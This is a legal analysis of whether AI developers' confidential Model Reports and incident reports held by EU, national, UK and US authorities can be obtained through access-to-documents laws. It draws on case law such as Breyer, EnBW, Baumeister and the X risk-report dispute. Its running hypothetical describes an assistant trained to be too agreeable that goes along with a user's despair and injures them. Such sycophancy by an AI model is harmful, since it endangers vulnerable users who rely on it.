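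During the case, Breyer uncovered the blacked-out text in one document and published it online. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, this did not affect whether the REA's refusal was lawful, but the General Court made him pay the extra costs he had caused.

### Does Article 78 override the access regulation?

An EU regulation on research funding and the grant agreement barred the REA from disclosing iBorderCtrl material marked "confidential" during the project and for four years afterwards. Neither the funding regulation nor the access regulation took precedence, so the General Court applied both in a way that made them compatible. It treated the "confidential" label as a sign that a document was sensitive, but the REA still had to check which parts of the document, if any, an exception covered.

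Article 78 of the AI Act probably works the same way, since it leaves other laws, including the access regulation, to determine what is confidential. EU legislators can expressly exclude confidential data from the right of access, as they did in Article 96 of the 2024 regulation that set up the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, but Article 78 contains no such exclusion.

The Commission could still rely on Article 78. According to Recital 167, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, confidentiality is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Officials could cite that purpose, and the article's protection of investigations, when explaining how a release would cause harm. But they would have to connect that harm to particular passages of the documents, and *Breyer* suggests that a general warning about lost trust would not be enough. A future court might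 distinguish *Breyer* because the iBorderCtrl group had chosen to apply for public money, while an AI developer must answer its regulator.

### Energy figures and the emissions rule

The Commission must assume an overriding public interest in disclosing information that "relates to emissions into the environment". This rule comes from Article 6 of Regulation 1367/2006, which applies the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, to the EU's institutions. The Commission therefore can't withhold such information to protect commercial interests, however strong they are. It can still rely on the exceptions for public security and for investigations into possible breaches of EU law.

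Developers have to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation, so a campaigner might request the figure as information on emissions. But using electricity isn't the same as emitting something. In a 2016 case about the weedkiller glyphosate, the Court of Justice read "emissions" broadly enough to include foreseeable emissions from a product's normal use, and data that lets the public check the official assessment of those emissions. The Court also said that not all information with a link to emissions qualifies.

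The rule would cover measured exhaust from gas turbines at a developer's own data center, but probably not a bare figure for the electricity used in training, because the resulting emissions depend on which power stations supplied the electricity. An estimate of the carbon dioxide from training a model is harder to classify, though it is much more likely to be covered than the electricity figure alone. But the AI Office may have no figure to release, because it may never have asked for the documentation.

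### What people have asked for so far

The Commission department that includes the AI Office received about 360 requests for documents in 2025, 5.6% of the Commission's total. Known requests about AI concern how officials make policy, and the problem has been delay more than secrecy. In September 2025 a lawyer asked for the AI Office's slides on how the AI Act fits with other EU laws, and the Commission released them after extending its deadline once (Schmalenberger (2025), *AI Act presentation*). Veale (*All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*) and Gorwa (*Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*) both asked for the responses of companies and others to a Commission public consultation.

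An older request took much longer. In April 2023 a campaign group asked the Commission's trade department for its documents about the proposed AI Act. It received nothing until August, after it had complained to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman reports that the Commission then found 14 documents, released three in full and most of another seven, and withheld two entirely.

None of these documents is much like a Model Report, which a company writes in confidence about its own product. The Commission has been less willing to release that kind of document. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with a request* concerns a mining company that had applied for special status under EU law. The Commission refused to release either the application or its own assessment of it, to protect the company's commercial interests.

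### What the Commission would probably release from the sample report

Suppose a journalist requests the sample report once the assistant is on sale, the AI Office has no investigation under way, and the Commission examines the report individually.

The Commission should release the bare test figures, because they would be of little use to rivals. The developer would cite *Breyer*, where the analysis of the software's errors stayed secret, but that analysis was bound up with the group's methods, whereas here officials can black out the test's design and release the result. If a court held that the figures were commercially sensitive, the journalist would have a stronger argument for an overriding public interest than Breyer had, because the public already uses the assistant and some users are vulnerable. The journalist would still have to prove that interest without having seen the figures.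 A public warning from the AI Office could also weaken the argument by giving people most of what they need to protect themselves.

The Commission would withhold the passage on the security of the weights as a trade secret, and could plausibly add that a stolen systemic-risk model would endanger public security. No public interest can override the public-security reason.

Most of the developer's frank view of the cause would probably stay secret too. Any explanation of how the training made the assistant too agreeable would reveal the developer's methods, much like the risk analysis in *Breyer*. The Commission would find it harder to justify withholding a general sentence saying that the assistant sometimes goes along with a user's despair, because that sentence describes how the product behaves and avoiding embarrassment isn't a commercial interest.

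The planned fix would stay secret at first, as the iBorderCtrl progress reports did. Once the fix had lost its commercial value, the journalist could make a new request, and the Commission would have to consider whether its reasons for refusing still applied.

The serious incident report would be harder to get. The developer submits it after someone has been hurt, when the AI Office is most likely to be investigating, and officials could reasonably fear that publishing the developer's account would influence witnesses or reveal their next questions. The report also contains the injured user's medical details, which the Commission would black out even if the user made the request, because any copy released under the access regulation would be open to everyone.

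## When can the Commission refuse a whole class of documents?

The Commission can refuse to release the sample report without examining it if a general presumption of confidentiality applies. This presumption, which the EU courts developed case by case, allows an institution to assume that releasing any document of a certain kind would cause harm. No court has decided whether a presumption applies to what developers send the AI Office. If one does, a journalist who asks for the sample report will probably get nothing, not even the test figures.

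### What the presumption replaces

When a presumption applies, the Commission only has to show that the document belongs to the protected class, instead of examining each passage as it usually would. It also doesn't have to release the harmless passages, because the Court of Justice has ruled that the duty to give partial access doesn't cover such documents.

A requester can rebut the presumption by showing that it shouldn't apply to the document requested, or that an overriding public interest requires the document's release. Someone who has never seen a document can rarely prove that releasing it would be harmless. An overriding public interest is just as hard to prove, especially because transparency carries less weight when the Commission is enforcing the law than when it is helping to make it. The EU General Court confirmed this in *Edward William Batchelor v European Commission* (2026).

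For these reasons, the presumption usually decides the case. The EU General Court's *Huhtamaki Holding Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) describes the presumption for state aid documents as "not irrebuttable", but Huhtamaki still lost. Refusals based on investigations seem especially contentious. According to the European Commission, the exception for investigations made up 8.0% of the exceptions it cited in its first replies in 2025, and 21.5% of those it cited when requesters asked it to reconsider. The figures don't show how often officials relied on a presumption.

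### State aid, mergers and cartels

The Court of Justice first accepted a general presumption in 2010, in a case about state aid, the subsidies that governments give to companies. Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau, a German glassmaker, wanted documents from the Commission's files on aid it had received. State aid rules let the government that granted the aid see the file, but not the company that received it. The Court reasoned that this limit would be pointless if the company could get the same file through an access request. It therefore allowed the Commission to presume that releasing the file would harm the purpose of its investigation.

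Two judgments on mergers followed in 2012. Odile Jacob, a French publisher, and Agrofert, a Czech company, had each asked for the Commission's file on a merger between other companies. Judge Lenaerts explains in *Speaking Notes* that the Court presumed release would harm the merging companies' commercial interests and the investigation. Companies that want to merge must tell the Commission about their plans and markets, and in return the merger rules require the Commission to keep the information confidential and use it only for limited purposes.

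The Court also held that the commercial presumption continues after the Commission closes a merger case, partly because companies might cooperate less if they expected publication later. Developers make a similar argument about candor. The Court treated the risk of less cooperation as a reasonable concern, without citing evidence of how companies had behaved. In *Breyer*, by contrast, the General Court rejected a similar fear about researchers.

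The presumption came to cover cartel files in *EnBW*. EnBW, a German energy company, wanted compensation from a cartel that sold switchgear, equipment used to control electricity networks. It asked for the Commission's entire file on the cartel. In 2012 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal, and JD Supra reports that it required the Commission to review each document and give strong reasons for withholding it.

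The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2014, as described in Lexgo's *The Court of Justice allows the Commission to rely on general presumptions* (2014). Competition law lets the accused companies, and to a lesser extent those who complain about them, see parts of the file, and restricts what they can do with it. The Court thought a general right of access would upset this balance. It added that the investigation wasn't necessarily over, because cartel members were still challenging the Commission's decision and the Commission might have to reopen the case if it lost. EnBW's claim for compensation didn't change the result, because the company hadn't shown that it needed the file, a point quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Access to information as a procedural right of a cartel victim*.

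### A narrower request: CDC Hydrogene Peroxide

CDC Hydrogene Peroxide, a company that pursues compensation for cartel victims, had been more successful in 2011. It asked only for the table of contents of the file on the hydrogen peroxide cartel, to which Evonik Degussa had confessed.

The General Court ruled against the Commission. According to Lexgo's *General Court rules against Commission decision to deny access to the index*, the judges found that the table contained no commercially sensitive information and that the Commission hadn't shown how releasing it would harm investigations. The Commission wanted to protect its leniency programme, but the judges replied that claims for compensation also help to enforce competition law.

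The results in *CDC* and *EnBW* are easier to reconcile than the reasoning, because CDC wanted a list of documents and EnBW wanted all the documents on such a list. But the General Court in *CDC* demanded proof of harm, whereas the Court of Justice, the higher court, let the Commission presume harm in *EnBW*. The General Court had already moved away from demanding proof before *EnBW*. In 2013 it let the Commission withhold the full text of its decision on a bitumen cartel from the Dutch government, which was considering claims for compensation (Lexgo's *General Court confirms rebuttable presumption* (2013)).

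*CDC* may still help people who ask for very little information. A journalist could request the AI Office's list of serious incident reports, if it keeps one, with the date it received each. The list would reveal nothing about how a model works, but it would show what the Office knew and when.

The courts have since accepted presumptions for other investigations. In *LPN and Republic of Finland v European Commission* (2013), the Court of Justice accepted one for the stage when the Commission presses a government to comply with EU law before taking it to court. In May 2026 the General Court applied a presumption to an investigation into an alleged breach of EU law, according to MLex's *Novis Insurance loses appeal against EU Commission over documents access* (2026).

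### Why medicines are different

Drug companies have to submit study reports to the European Medicines Agency before they can sell a new medicine. After approving one medicine for people and another for animals, the agency decided to release redacted versions of the reports. PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health argued that the agency should have presumed the entire reports were confidential.

They lost in both courts, but for different reasons. The EU General Court held that no general presumption protected PTC's clinical study report because, unlike competition law, the laws on medicines don't reserve access to the file for particular people (*Judgment of the General Court (Second Chamber) of 5 February 2018*). According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, the Court of Justice ruled on appeal in 2020 that the agency was not obliged to apply a presumption.

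Plesner's *EU-Domstolen afviser generel formodning for fortrolighed for kliniske og toksikologiske forsøg* (2020) reads the appeal judgment as confirming that there is no general presumption of confidentiality for clinical and toxicological study reports, and notes that the Court's adviser had argued for one. But a ruling that an agency doesn't have to presume harm leaves open whether it may do so. A case note, *We Can Only Presume* (2021), criticizes the judgment for leaving the relationship between presumptions and commercial interests "shrouded in mist".

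This gap matters for AI because the medicines agency wanted to release the reports and the companies wanted to stop it. The cases therefore suggest that a developer is unlikely to succeed in forcing the Commission to treat its Model Report as secret. They are less helpful to a journalist when the Commission itself wants to withhold the report.

### The dispute over X's risk report

The closest digital precedent comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Each year the largest platforms must assess how their services could spread illegal content, endanger children or cause other serious harm, and send the Commission a report. The social media platform X submitted its first report on 14 September 2023, and a journalist requested it twelve days later.

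The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests, and the next day the journalist asked it to reconsider. In December the Commission opened a formal investigation into X. It refused again in June 2024, this time relying on a presumption that covered everything in the investigation file.

The delay helped the Commission because, without an extension, its deadline for reconsidering the request would have expired around the end of November, before there was any investigation to protect. Leino-Sandberg (2025), in *‘WARNING. Confidential documents. Not to be disclosed to anyone’ (Part 1)*, writes that the Commission misses its legal deadline in 85% of these reviews.

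The European Commission defended the refusal by comparing the case with a competition investigation. Both laws give it similar powers to demand information and impose fines, and both let the company under investigation, but not outsiders, see the file. The Commission also argued that platforms would trust it less if it released their reports. It told the European Ombudsman that these reports should be confidential from the day it receives them, whether or not it has opened a formal investigation, and even after a platform has published its own version.

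European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho rejected the comparison in her November 2025 *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*. In the cases where courts had accepted a presumption, the law was designed to keep the file from outsiders. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires platforms to publish their risk reports within three months of receiving an independent audit, whether or not the Commission is investigating them. Platforms can black out sensitive passages, but Anjinho thought it unreasonable to treat a whole document as secret when it was written partly for publication.

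X published a redacted report in November 2024, on the last day allowed. The journalist complained that key parts were missing. The Commission didn't challenge X's redactions and rejected Anjinho's recommendation to examine the full report.

The Commission gave several reasons for this, some better than others. It feared that if X didn't respond to a consultation, officials would have to decide for themselves which passages were sensitive. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), Anjinho replied that by that reasoning the Commission could never release a document written by an outside company. The objection seems right, since officials must judge for themselves even when a company responds.

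The Commission also described the wish to understand a platform's risks as a private interest, however many people share it. In AsktheEU's *X's DSA risk assessment*, one person who asked for the report had compared it to a restaurant health inspection. Anjinho answered that platforms can enable sexual violence and violations of children's rights, which harm society as well as the victims. The Commission has some support in *Batchelor*, where the General Court called other companies' interest in its reasoning private. But a company that wants to plan its legal strategy has a narrower interest than millions of people who want to know whether a service is safe.

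Anjinho closed the case in May 2026 with a finding of maladministration, so the dispute has produced no court ruling.

The EU General Court left part of this question open in *Batchelor*. Edward Batchelor, a lawyer for TikTok's owner ByteDance, had requested internal documents about the Commission's decision to regulate the company under the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on the largest technology companies. The Commission identified 15 documents and justified its refusal partly by a presumption borrowed from competition law. The court upheld the refusal because the documents were closely connected to a lawsuit that ByteDance had brought. It didn't decide whether the exception for investigations applied.

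### The Commission's 2024 rules

In December 2024 the Commission adopted internal rules that list the kinds of documents it presumes confidential. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* says this was the Commission's first formal list, and that it included documents from procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act without citing a supporting court ruling. Leino-Sandberg objects that the rules also cover every opinion of the Commission's lawyers and set almost no time limit.

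The Commission told the Ombudsman that these rules "recognise" a presumption for Digital Services Act documents. It wrote them about six months after refusing the journalist's request, so they are weak evidence that the presumption already existed. The General Court has also held that an institution's internal rules can't reduce the rights in the access regulation. The list still matters in practice because officials will probably follow it and few requesters can afford to sue.

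Two lawsuits challenge the rules. The campaign group Access Info brought the first with Leino-Sandberg and Emilio De Capitani, and announced it in *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission's new access to documents rules* (2025). The environmental group ClientEarth (2025) sued that September, after the Commission refused its request to repeal the rules. In its *Request for internal review*, ClientEarth objected, among other things, that the rules extend how long presumptions last.

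The General Court did not decide either case in 2025 and appears not to have done so by early December 2026. The rules remain in force. The Ombudsman has declined to judge them until the court does, but continues to examine individual refusals.

### Are presumptions justified?

The best argument for presumptions is that they protect the access rules that legislators designed for a particular procedure. A company accused of breaking competition law cannot see the evidence until the Commission issues its preliminary findings, and can use what it learns only for limited purposes. It would be odd if a stranger could obtain the same documents earlier and publish them. Even a heavily redacted document can reveal what investigators know to a company, or harm the reputation of a company that later turns out to be innocent. Presumptions also save work, since a cartel file can contain thousands of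 documents.

Leino-Sandberg argues that the courts have gone too far. In her view, presumptions fit badly with the access regulation and let the Commission keep many of its most important activities from the public, including its control of mergers and state aid. She is a party to one of the lawsuits, but she also writes from experience as a researcher who regularly requests documents. Hanna, in recommendations written for Access Info, asks only that officials weigh arguments about the public interest even when they rely on a presumption. The case law already allows requesters to make those arguments, so her complaint is mainly that officials dismiss them too easily.

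A presumption is easier to defend for a large file in an ongoing case than for a single report that a company files routinely, because officials could read the report in a day and no investigation depends on it. In X's case, Anjinho pointed out that the investigation covered much less than the report, and that reports on similar subjects arrive every year. A presumption could therefore keep a platform's reports from being examined for years. The same could happen under the AI Act, because developers regularly update the Model Reports for their most capable models.

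### Is a Model Report more like a cartel file or a medicines file?

The Commission could argue that the AI Act closely resembles competition law in its investigative powers, duty of confidentiality and limits on access to the file. The Commission's implementing regulation treats people who volunteer documents for an open case as agreeing that the accused company may get access to them, but it gives the public no similar access.

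The Commission could also point out, as it couldn't in X's case, that developers don't have to publish their full Model Reports. Anjinho's main objection therefore doesn't apply to AI.

A journalist could reply that the sample report is much more like a study of a medicine. The developer prepared it to put a product on the market, and nobody had accused the developer of anything. The report describes risks to people who now use the assistant. The rules on access to the file apply only once the Commission brings a case, so an access request made before then can't get around them.

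The comparison with medicines isn't perfect, because the medicines agency decides whether a drug can be sold, while the AI Office doesn't approve models before release. EU law also stops rival drug companies from relying on a company's study data for several years, even if the data is public. A developer has no such protection for a training method. But that lack of protection is a reason to black out the training method, which officials can do only if they examine the report.

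For a report filed routinely, the journalist has the better argument. The courts have accepted presumptions to protect particular procedures, and there is no procedure to protect when the AI Office simply receives a Model Report and files it. The position changes as the Office begins to investigate:

| Document | Closest precedent | Can the Commission presume harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report, no investigation | PTC and MSD | Probably not |
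| Answer to an information request, no formal case | Informal inquiries to governments | Unclear |
| Any document in the file of an open case | EnBW | Probably |
| The same document after the case closes | EnBW and the merger cases | Possibly, to protect commercial interests |

**Information requests.** The courts have accepted a presumption for "pilot" procedures, in which the Commission informally asks a government about a possible breach of EU law before formally accusing it. The Commission could argue that its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 served the same purpose, because they concerned particular incidents. That argument would be weaker for the requests it sent to more than 30 companies in August, which look more like routine supervision. The pilot cases also involved negotiations with governments, and a court might not extend the presumption to companies.

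Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, the sample report can become part of the file even if the developer submitted it months earlier, as happened with X's report. The Commission maintains that it must apply the facts and law as they stand when it decides on a request, not when the request arrived. In *EnBW*, the presumption applied to documents because they were in the file, whatever they contained, so it may not help a journalist to argue that the report has become no more sensitive.

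**Closed cases.** The investigation is probably not over while the developer is challenging a fine in court. If the Commission closes the case without finding a breach, it can reopen it, for example if the developer gave it misleading information or the model's risks change significantly. A court would probably not treat the investigation as ongoing just because it could be reopened, since otherwise no investigation would ever end. Even after the investigation ends, the Commission could presume that disclosure would harm the developer's commercial interests, as in the merger cases, although a fix for an old model may have little commercial value left.

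These distinctions could soon affect access to what OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's intrusions. Until the Commission opens a formal case against them, it would struggle to use *EnBW* to refuse requests for those documents. Once it does, it could use *EnBW* to refuse even requests it had already received. Journalists therefore have good reason to ask early, but they often learn that a document exists only after an incident becomes news, when the Commission is probably already considering an investigation.

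## Can the documents be obtained from national authorities?

Obtaining the documents depends on national access laws, which differ enough that a passage released in one country could stay secret in another. But national authorities will seldom hold the sample report, because the AI Office supervises its developer directly.

### How a national authority gets a copy

In 2026, the EU changed how the AI Office and national authorities divide the supervision of AI systems. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. This is true of the sample assistant. National authorities still supervise AI in critical infrastructure and in regulated products such as medical devices, as well as some of the systems that banks, police forces and border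 agencies provide.

A developer's document could still reach national authorities in several ways. The developer might send it, since the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The AI Office must also pass on relevant information about serious incidents involving the high-risk systems it supervises. And if a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

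An ordinary chat assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so the sample report would most likely reach a national authority because of another company's product. Suppose that company builds a medical device on the developer's model, and the authority suspects that the device gives dangerous advice. The AI Office might send the authority the test figures and the passage on their cause, but leave out the part on the security of the weights. Article 78 would require the authority to protect this material, as the AI Office does.

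Which country's authority holds the documents depends on the case. Any investigating authority can request information about a model. Information about incidents involving high-risk systems goes to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which would be Ireland for several large American developers.

### Whose rules apply when a document changes hands

National rules govern requests to national authorities, even for documents that came from an EU institution, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Kingdom of Sweden v. Commission of the European Communities and Others* (2007). A journalist whom the Commission has refused a document can therefore request it under national law from a national authority that holds it.

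Under Article 5 of the access regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001), a national authority that is asked for a document "originating from an institution" must consult that institution unless the answer is clear. Its decision must not jeopardize the regulation's aims. It can also pass the request to the institution. Article 5 gives the Commission no veto, but an unsure official can easily refer the journalist back to the Commission.

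It's less clear whether Article 5 covers a report that the developer wrote and the AI Office forwarded. The Swedish case suggests it does, although that case concerned documents a member state had sent to the Commission. IFAW, an animal welfare group, asked the Commission for letters from German authorities about enlarging an aircraft factory on a protected site. Germany objected under Article 4(5), which lets a member state ask an institution not to release a document "originating from" that state without its agreement. The Commission treated the objection as final.

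The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the refusal. It read "originating" to cover every document that a state hands over, whoever wrote it. But it ruled that a state can object only on the grounds listed in the access regulation, and must give its reasons. If the state gives none, the Commission must release the document unless it thinks an exception applies. A properly reasoned objection binds the Commission, but the requester can challenge it in the EU courts.

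If "originating" means the same in Article 5 as in Article 4(5), national authorities must consult the AI Office about any developer's document that it forwarded. That reading is uncertain, because the court refused to interpret Article 4(5) by comparing it with Article 5.

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, anyone who wants to disclose information that national authorities have exchanged in confidence with each other or with the Commission must first consult the national authority that supplied it. The rule is badly drafted, and on one reading it applies only to AI that police, border or asylum authorities use. It doesn't mention consulting the AI Office about information that the AI Office supplied.

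### Sweden

Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act, which is part of the country's constitution, gives the public a right to read any official document, including those that an authority receives from a company. Parliament can restrict this right only to protect interests that the Act lists, such as national security, official supervision, and the economic circumstances of people and companies. The detailed grounds for secrecy are mainly in the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act of 2009. An official who can't find a ground that applies must release the document.

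One ground for secrecy in Swedish law protects business information that state authorities receive while supervising companies. It applies only if officials can assume that release would harm the company, and only to the kinds of supervision that the government has listed in an ordinance. Another ground covers information that an authority receives from a foreign or EU body under binding EU law. For this ground, officials ask whether release would make it harder for Sweden to take part in the cooperation.

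Officials might therefore treat the same page differently depending on who sent it. If the developer sent the test figures, it would have to worry about how officials assess the harm that disclosure would do to its business. If the AI Office sent them, officials would give its objection a lot of weight, because Sweden would want to keep receiving such information.

Swedish officials, unlike the Commission, can also restrict what a recipient does with information, and they must release it with such a restriction if that would remove the risk of harm. They could let the injured user read the engineers' view of the cause on condition that the user doesn't pass it on, so no rival would learn anything. The user would probably have to explain who they were, which Swedish requesters normally don't have to do. The restriction might also stop the user from showing the passage to a court, which is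 the main reason the user wants it.

### Germany

Germany's Freedom of Information Act gives everyone a right to information from federal authorities. Its exception for trade secrets is stricter than the EU's, because officials can't release a trade secret without the owner's consent, even if disclosure would serve the public interest. The exception would protect information about the security of the weights, details of the training method and, while it was new, the planned fix.

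The bare test figures are harder to fit into that exception, since German courts generally ask whether release would weaken a company against its competitors. But the Act also protects the work of regulatory authorities, and information that someone supplied in confidence and still has an interest in keeping confidential. A further exception covers anything that another law requires an authority to keep confidential, so it matters what Article 78 requires.

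Germany's law implementing the AI Act doesn't answer that question. Published in July 2026 as the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), it has no rules on public access and doesn't mention the Freedom of Information Act, so the ordinary access law still applies. It does include some provisions on secrecy:

- The authorities that enforce the AI Act can exchange trade secrets with each other, and with data protection, cybersecurity and competition authorities, when their work strictly requires it.
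- Staff of BaFin, the financial supervisor, must not reveal facts without authorization if the company, the authorities or someone else has an interest in keeping them secret. The duty continues after they leave, and also binds other German authorities that receive the facts.
- The Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator that supervises most AI systems in Germany, keeps a register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure that is closed to the public.

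The law creates no similar duty for the Bundesnetzagentur's staff, whose duty of secrecy comes from Article 78 and general administrative law. A company that supplies AI to banks therefore has a clearer claim to secrecy than one that supplies it to factories. The law applies only to AI systems and gives the Bundesnetzagentur no power of its own to demand a Model Report.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch Open Government Act requires authorities to withhold "business and manufacturing data" that a company gave them in confidence, even if the public interest favours release. They can withhold other competitively sensitive information only if protecting it matters more than releasing it. The same test applies when they withhold information to protect inspections and supervision.

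Dutch courts have interpreted business and manufacturing data narrowly, as information that reveals, for example, a company's technical processes, finances, customers or suppliers. An explanation of how the developer trained the assistant would qualify, but the failure rate alone probably wouldn't. Officials would then have to weigh the developer's interest against that of the assistant's users. If Article 78 leaves them free to do so, a journalist who wants only the figures probably has a better chance in the Netherlands than in Germany.

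Older information is also easier to obtain, because a Dutch authority that refuses to release information more than five years old generally has to explain why secrecy is still more important than openness.

All three countries accept requests from people abroad, so the American user could write to any of their authorities directly.

### When investors asked for the supervisor's file

Financial supervisors also collect confidential information from companies, and investors preparing lawsuits have tried to get it. The resulting cases are the best available guide to what "confidential" means for documents held by a national supervisor.

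Ewald Baumeister lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm running a Ponzi scheme. He asked BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, for a special audit report, other auditors' reports, and its internal documents and letters about the firm. BaFin refused. Two German courts ruled mostly in his favor, but the Federal Administrative Court thought they had protected too little of the information and asked the EU's highest court how far the secrecy rules for financial supervisors went.

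Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Ewald Baumeister* (2018), information in a supervisor's files is confidential if it isn't public and if its release would probably harm the interests of whoever supplied it or of someone else, or the system of supervision. Officials must assess this when they decide on the request, so a document that was confidential when the company submitted it may not be confidential later. The five-year presumption for business secrets applies to these files too, but not to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods and strategy.

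The court left each country free to close its supervisors' files completely or to open the parts that aren't confidential, so the judgment itself gave investors no right of access. Where national law opens those parts, as it does in Germany, somebody has to separate them from the confidential ones. BaFin's *Informationsblatt 2 zur DA IFG*, guidance for its own staff, tells them to assess each document separately as a rule, and recommends a table of contents showing which documents are confidential.

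Enzo Buccioni had an account with an Italian bank that went into compulsory liquidation in 2012, and he got only part of his money back. To decide whether to sue the bank and the Bank of Italy, he asked the Bank of Italy for documents about its supervision of the bank. It refused some of them because of professional secrecy.

EU banking law makes an exception to that secrecy for people directly concerned by a bank's bankruptcy or liquidation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *National financial supervisory authorities may have an obligation to disclose information* (2018), a press release on the judgment, explains that the exception can apply before anyone has filed a lawsuit, but sets strict conditions:

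- The applicant must give precise and consistent evidence that the information is plausibly relevant to a civil or commercial case, either under way or planned.
- The applicant must say specifically what the case is about, and can't use the information for anything else.
- The authority or court must weigh the applicant's interest against confidentiality for each piece of information.

The same press release covers *UBS Europe*, in which a company director wanted documents from Luxembourg's financial supervisor after it declared him untrustworthy and forced him to resign. The court said national judges should check whether the documents were connected to the complaints against him, and then weigh secrecy against his right to defend himself. That could help someone penalized by an AI regulator, but not an injured user.

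*Towards a Single Standard of Professional Secrecy for Financial Sector Supervisory Authorities* (Smits and Badenhoop, 2019) describes these cases as part of a slow move toward openness. It proposes a single standard of secrecy for the whole financial sector.

### Do the banking cases apply to AI?

*Baumeister* probably applies in part. Article 78 doesn't define confidential information, and neither did the financial directive in that case. Both are also meant to make companies and authorities willing to share information. *Handle with Care* (2019), a commentary on the judgment, says it has implications beyond the financial sector. At a minimum, a national authority would struggle to argue that Article 78 alone makes everything in its AI files confidential.

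But the *Baumeister* test might protect the test figures better than the General Court's test in *Akzo Nobel*. Releasing the figures would harm the developer's interests, if only because customers might leave and injured users might sue. The *Baumeister* test, as worded, doesn't require those interests to deserve protection. A national court applying Article 78 could borrow from either test, and its choice might decide the case.

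*Buccioni* is harder to apply because the court relied on a specific exception for failed banks. Article 78 has no exception for civil claims, so the injured user can't simply claim a bank customer's rights. But the financial directive bans all disclosure of confidential information outside a closed list of exceptions, while Article 78 defers to other laws. This leaves more room for a national law that lets claimants see an authority's evidence. A judge applying such a law could sensibly borrow the conditions from *Buccioni*, especially the ban on using the information for anything but the claim. That ban would address the developer's worry about rivals, which ordinary public access can't do.

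### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so developers generally share information with its AI Security Institute by agreement. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Anyone in the world can make a request, and officials normally have 20 working days to reply.

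If the developer had given the sample report to the institute, the institute would rely mainly on the exemption for information supplied in confidence. This exemption applies when the developer could successfully sue for breach of confidence over the release, and a written testing agreement would help to show that it could. Officials don't weigh the public interest as they usually would under the Act, but they have to consider it indirectly, because a court can excuse a breach of confidence that serves the public.

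The exemption covers only information that the institute obtained from someone else, so it doesn't easily fit the institute's own test results. To withhold those, officials could argue that release would harm national security or the developer's commercial interests, but they would have to weigh the public interest. A requester might therefore have a better chance of getting the institute's finding that an assistant encourages self-harm than the same finding by the developer. Information that comes from the intelligence agencies, or relates to them, has absolute protection, which could cover any testing that the institute did with them.

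In 2025 the department gave *New Scientist* records of how Peter Kyle, then its minister, had used ChatGPT in his official work. Those records showed how the government used a product, so their release is weak evidence of how officials would handle test results that a developer had supplied in confidence.

### US federal agencies

The federal Freedom of Information Act also lets anyone request documents. Its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person or company. For decades, lower courts generally asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

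The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, wanted to know how much money individual stores received from the food stamp program. A grocery trade association fought the release. The court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

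A developer would find this standard much easier to satisfy than the EU's rules. If a document reported that 3 of 1,000 test conversations went wrong, for example, the developer could point out that it had never published the figure and that the agency had promised to keep it private. It wouldn't have to explain how a rival could use the figure.

The requester's best answer is a 2016 amendment under which an agency can withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Federal courts have disagreed about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. If the agency must foresee harm to the company's business, the amendment restores some of the competitive-harm test that *Argus Leader* removed. The requester could also ask for the government's own test results, since the agency didn't obtain those from the company,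 but officials could still black out anything that revealed what the company had submitted.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. If agencies promise to keep developers' information private under that framework, the promise could decide a dispute over whether Exemption 4 applies.

### California and New York

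California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the law exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, whether or not their release would harm anyone. The same exemption covers employees' reports and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

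State officials can send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. Even legislators may receive redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). From January 2027 the public will get an annual summary of incidents that doesn't identify the companies.

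California may have no report to release. The Office of Emergency Services can approve federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows them doesn't also have to report to California. The injury in the sample case might not be reportable either, because SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, stolen weights and loss of control over a model.

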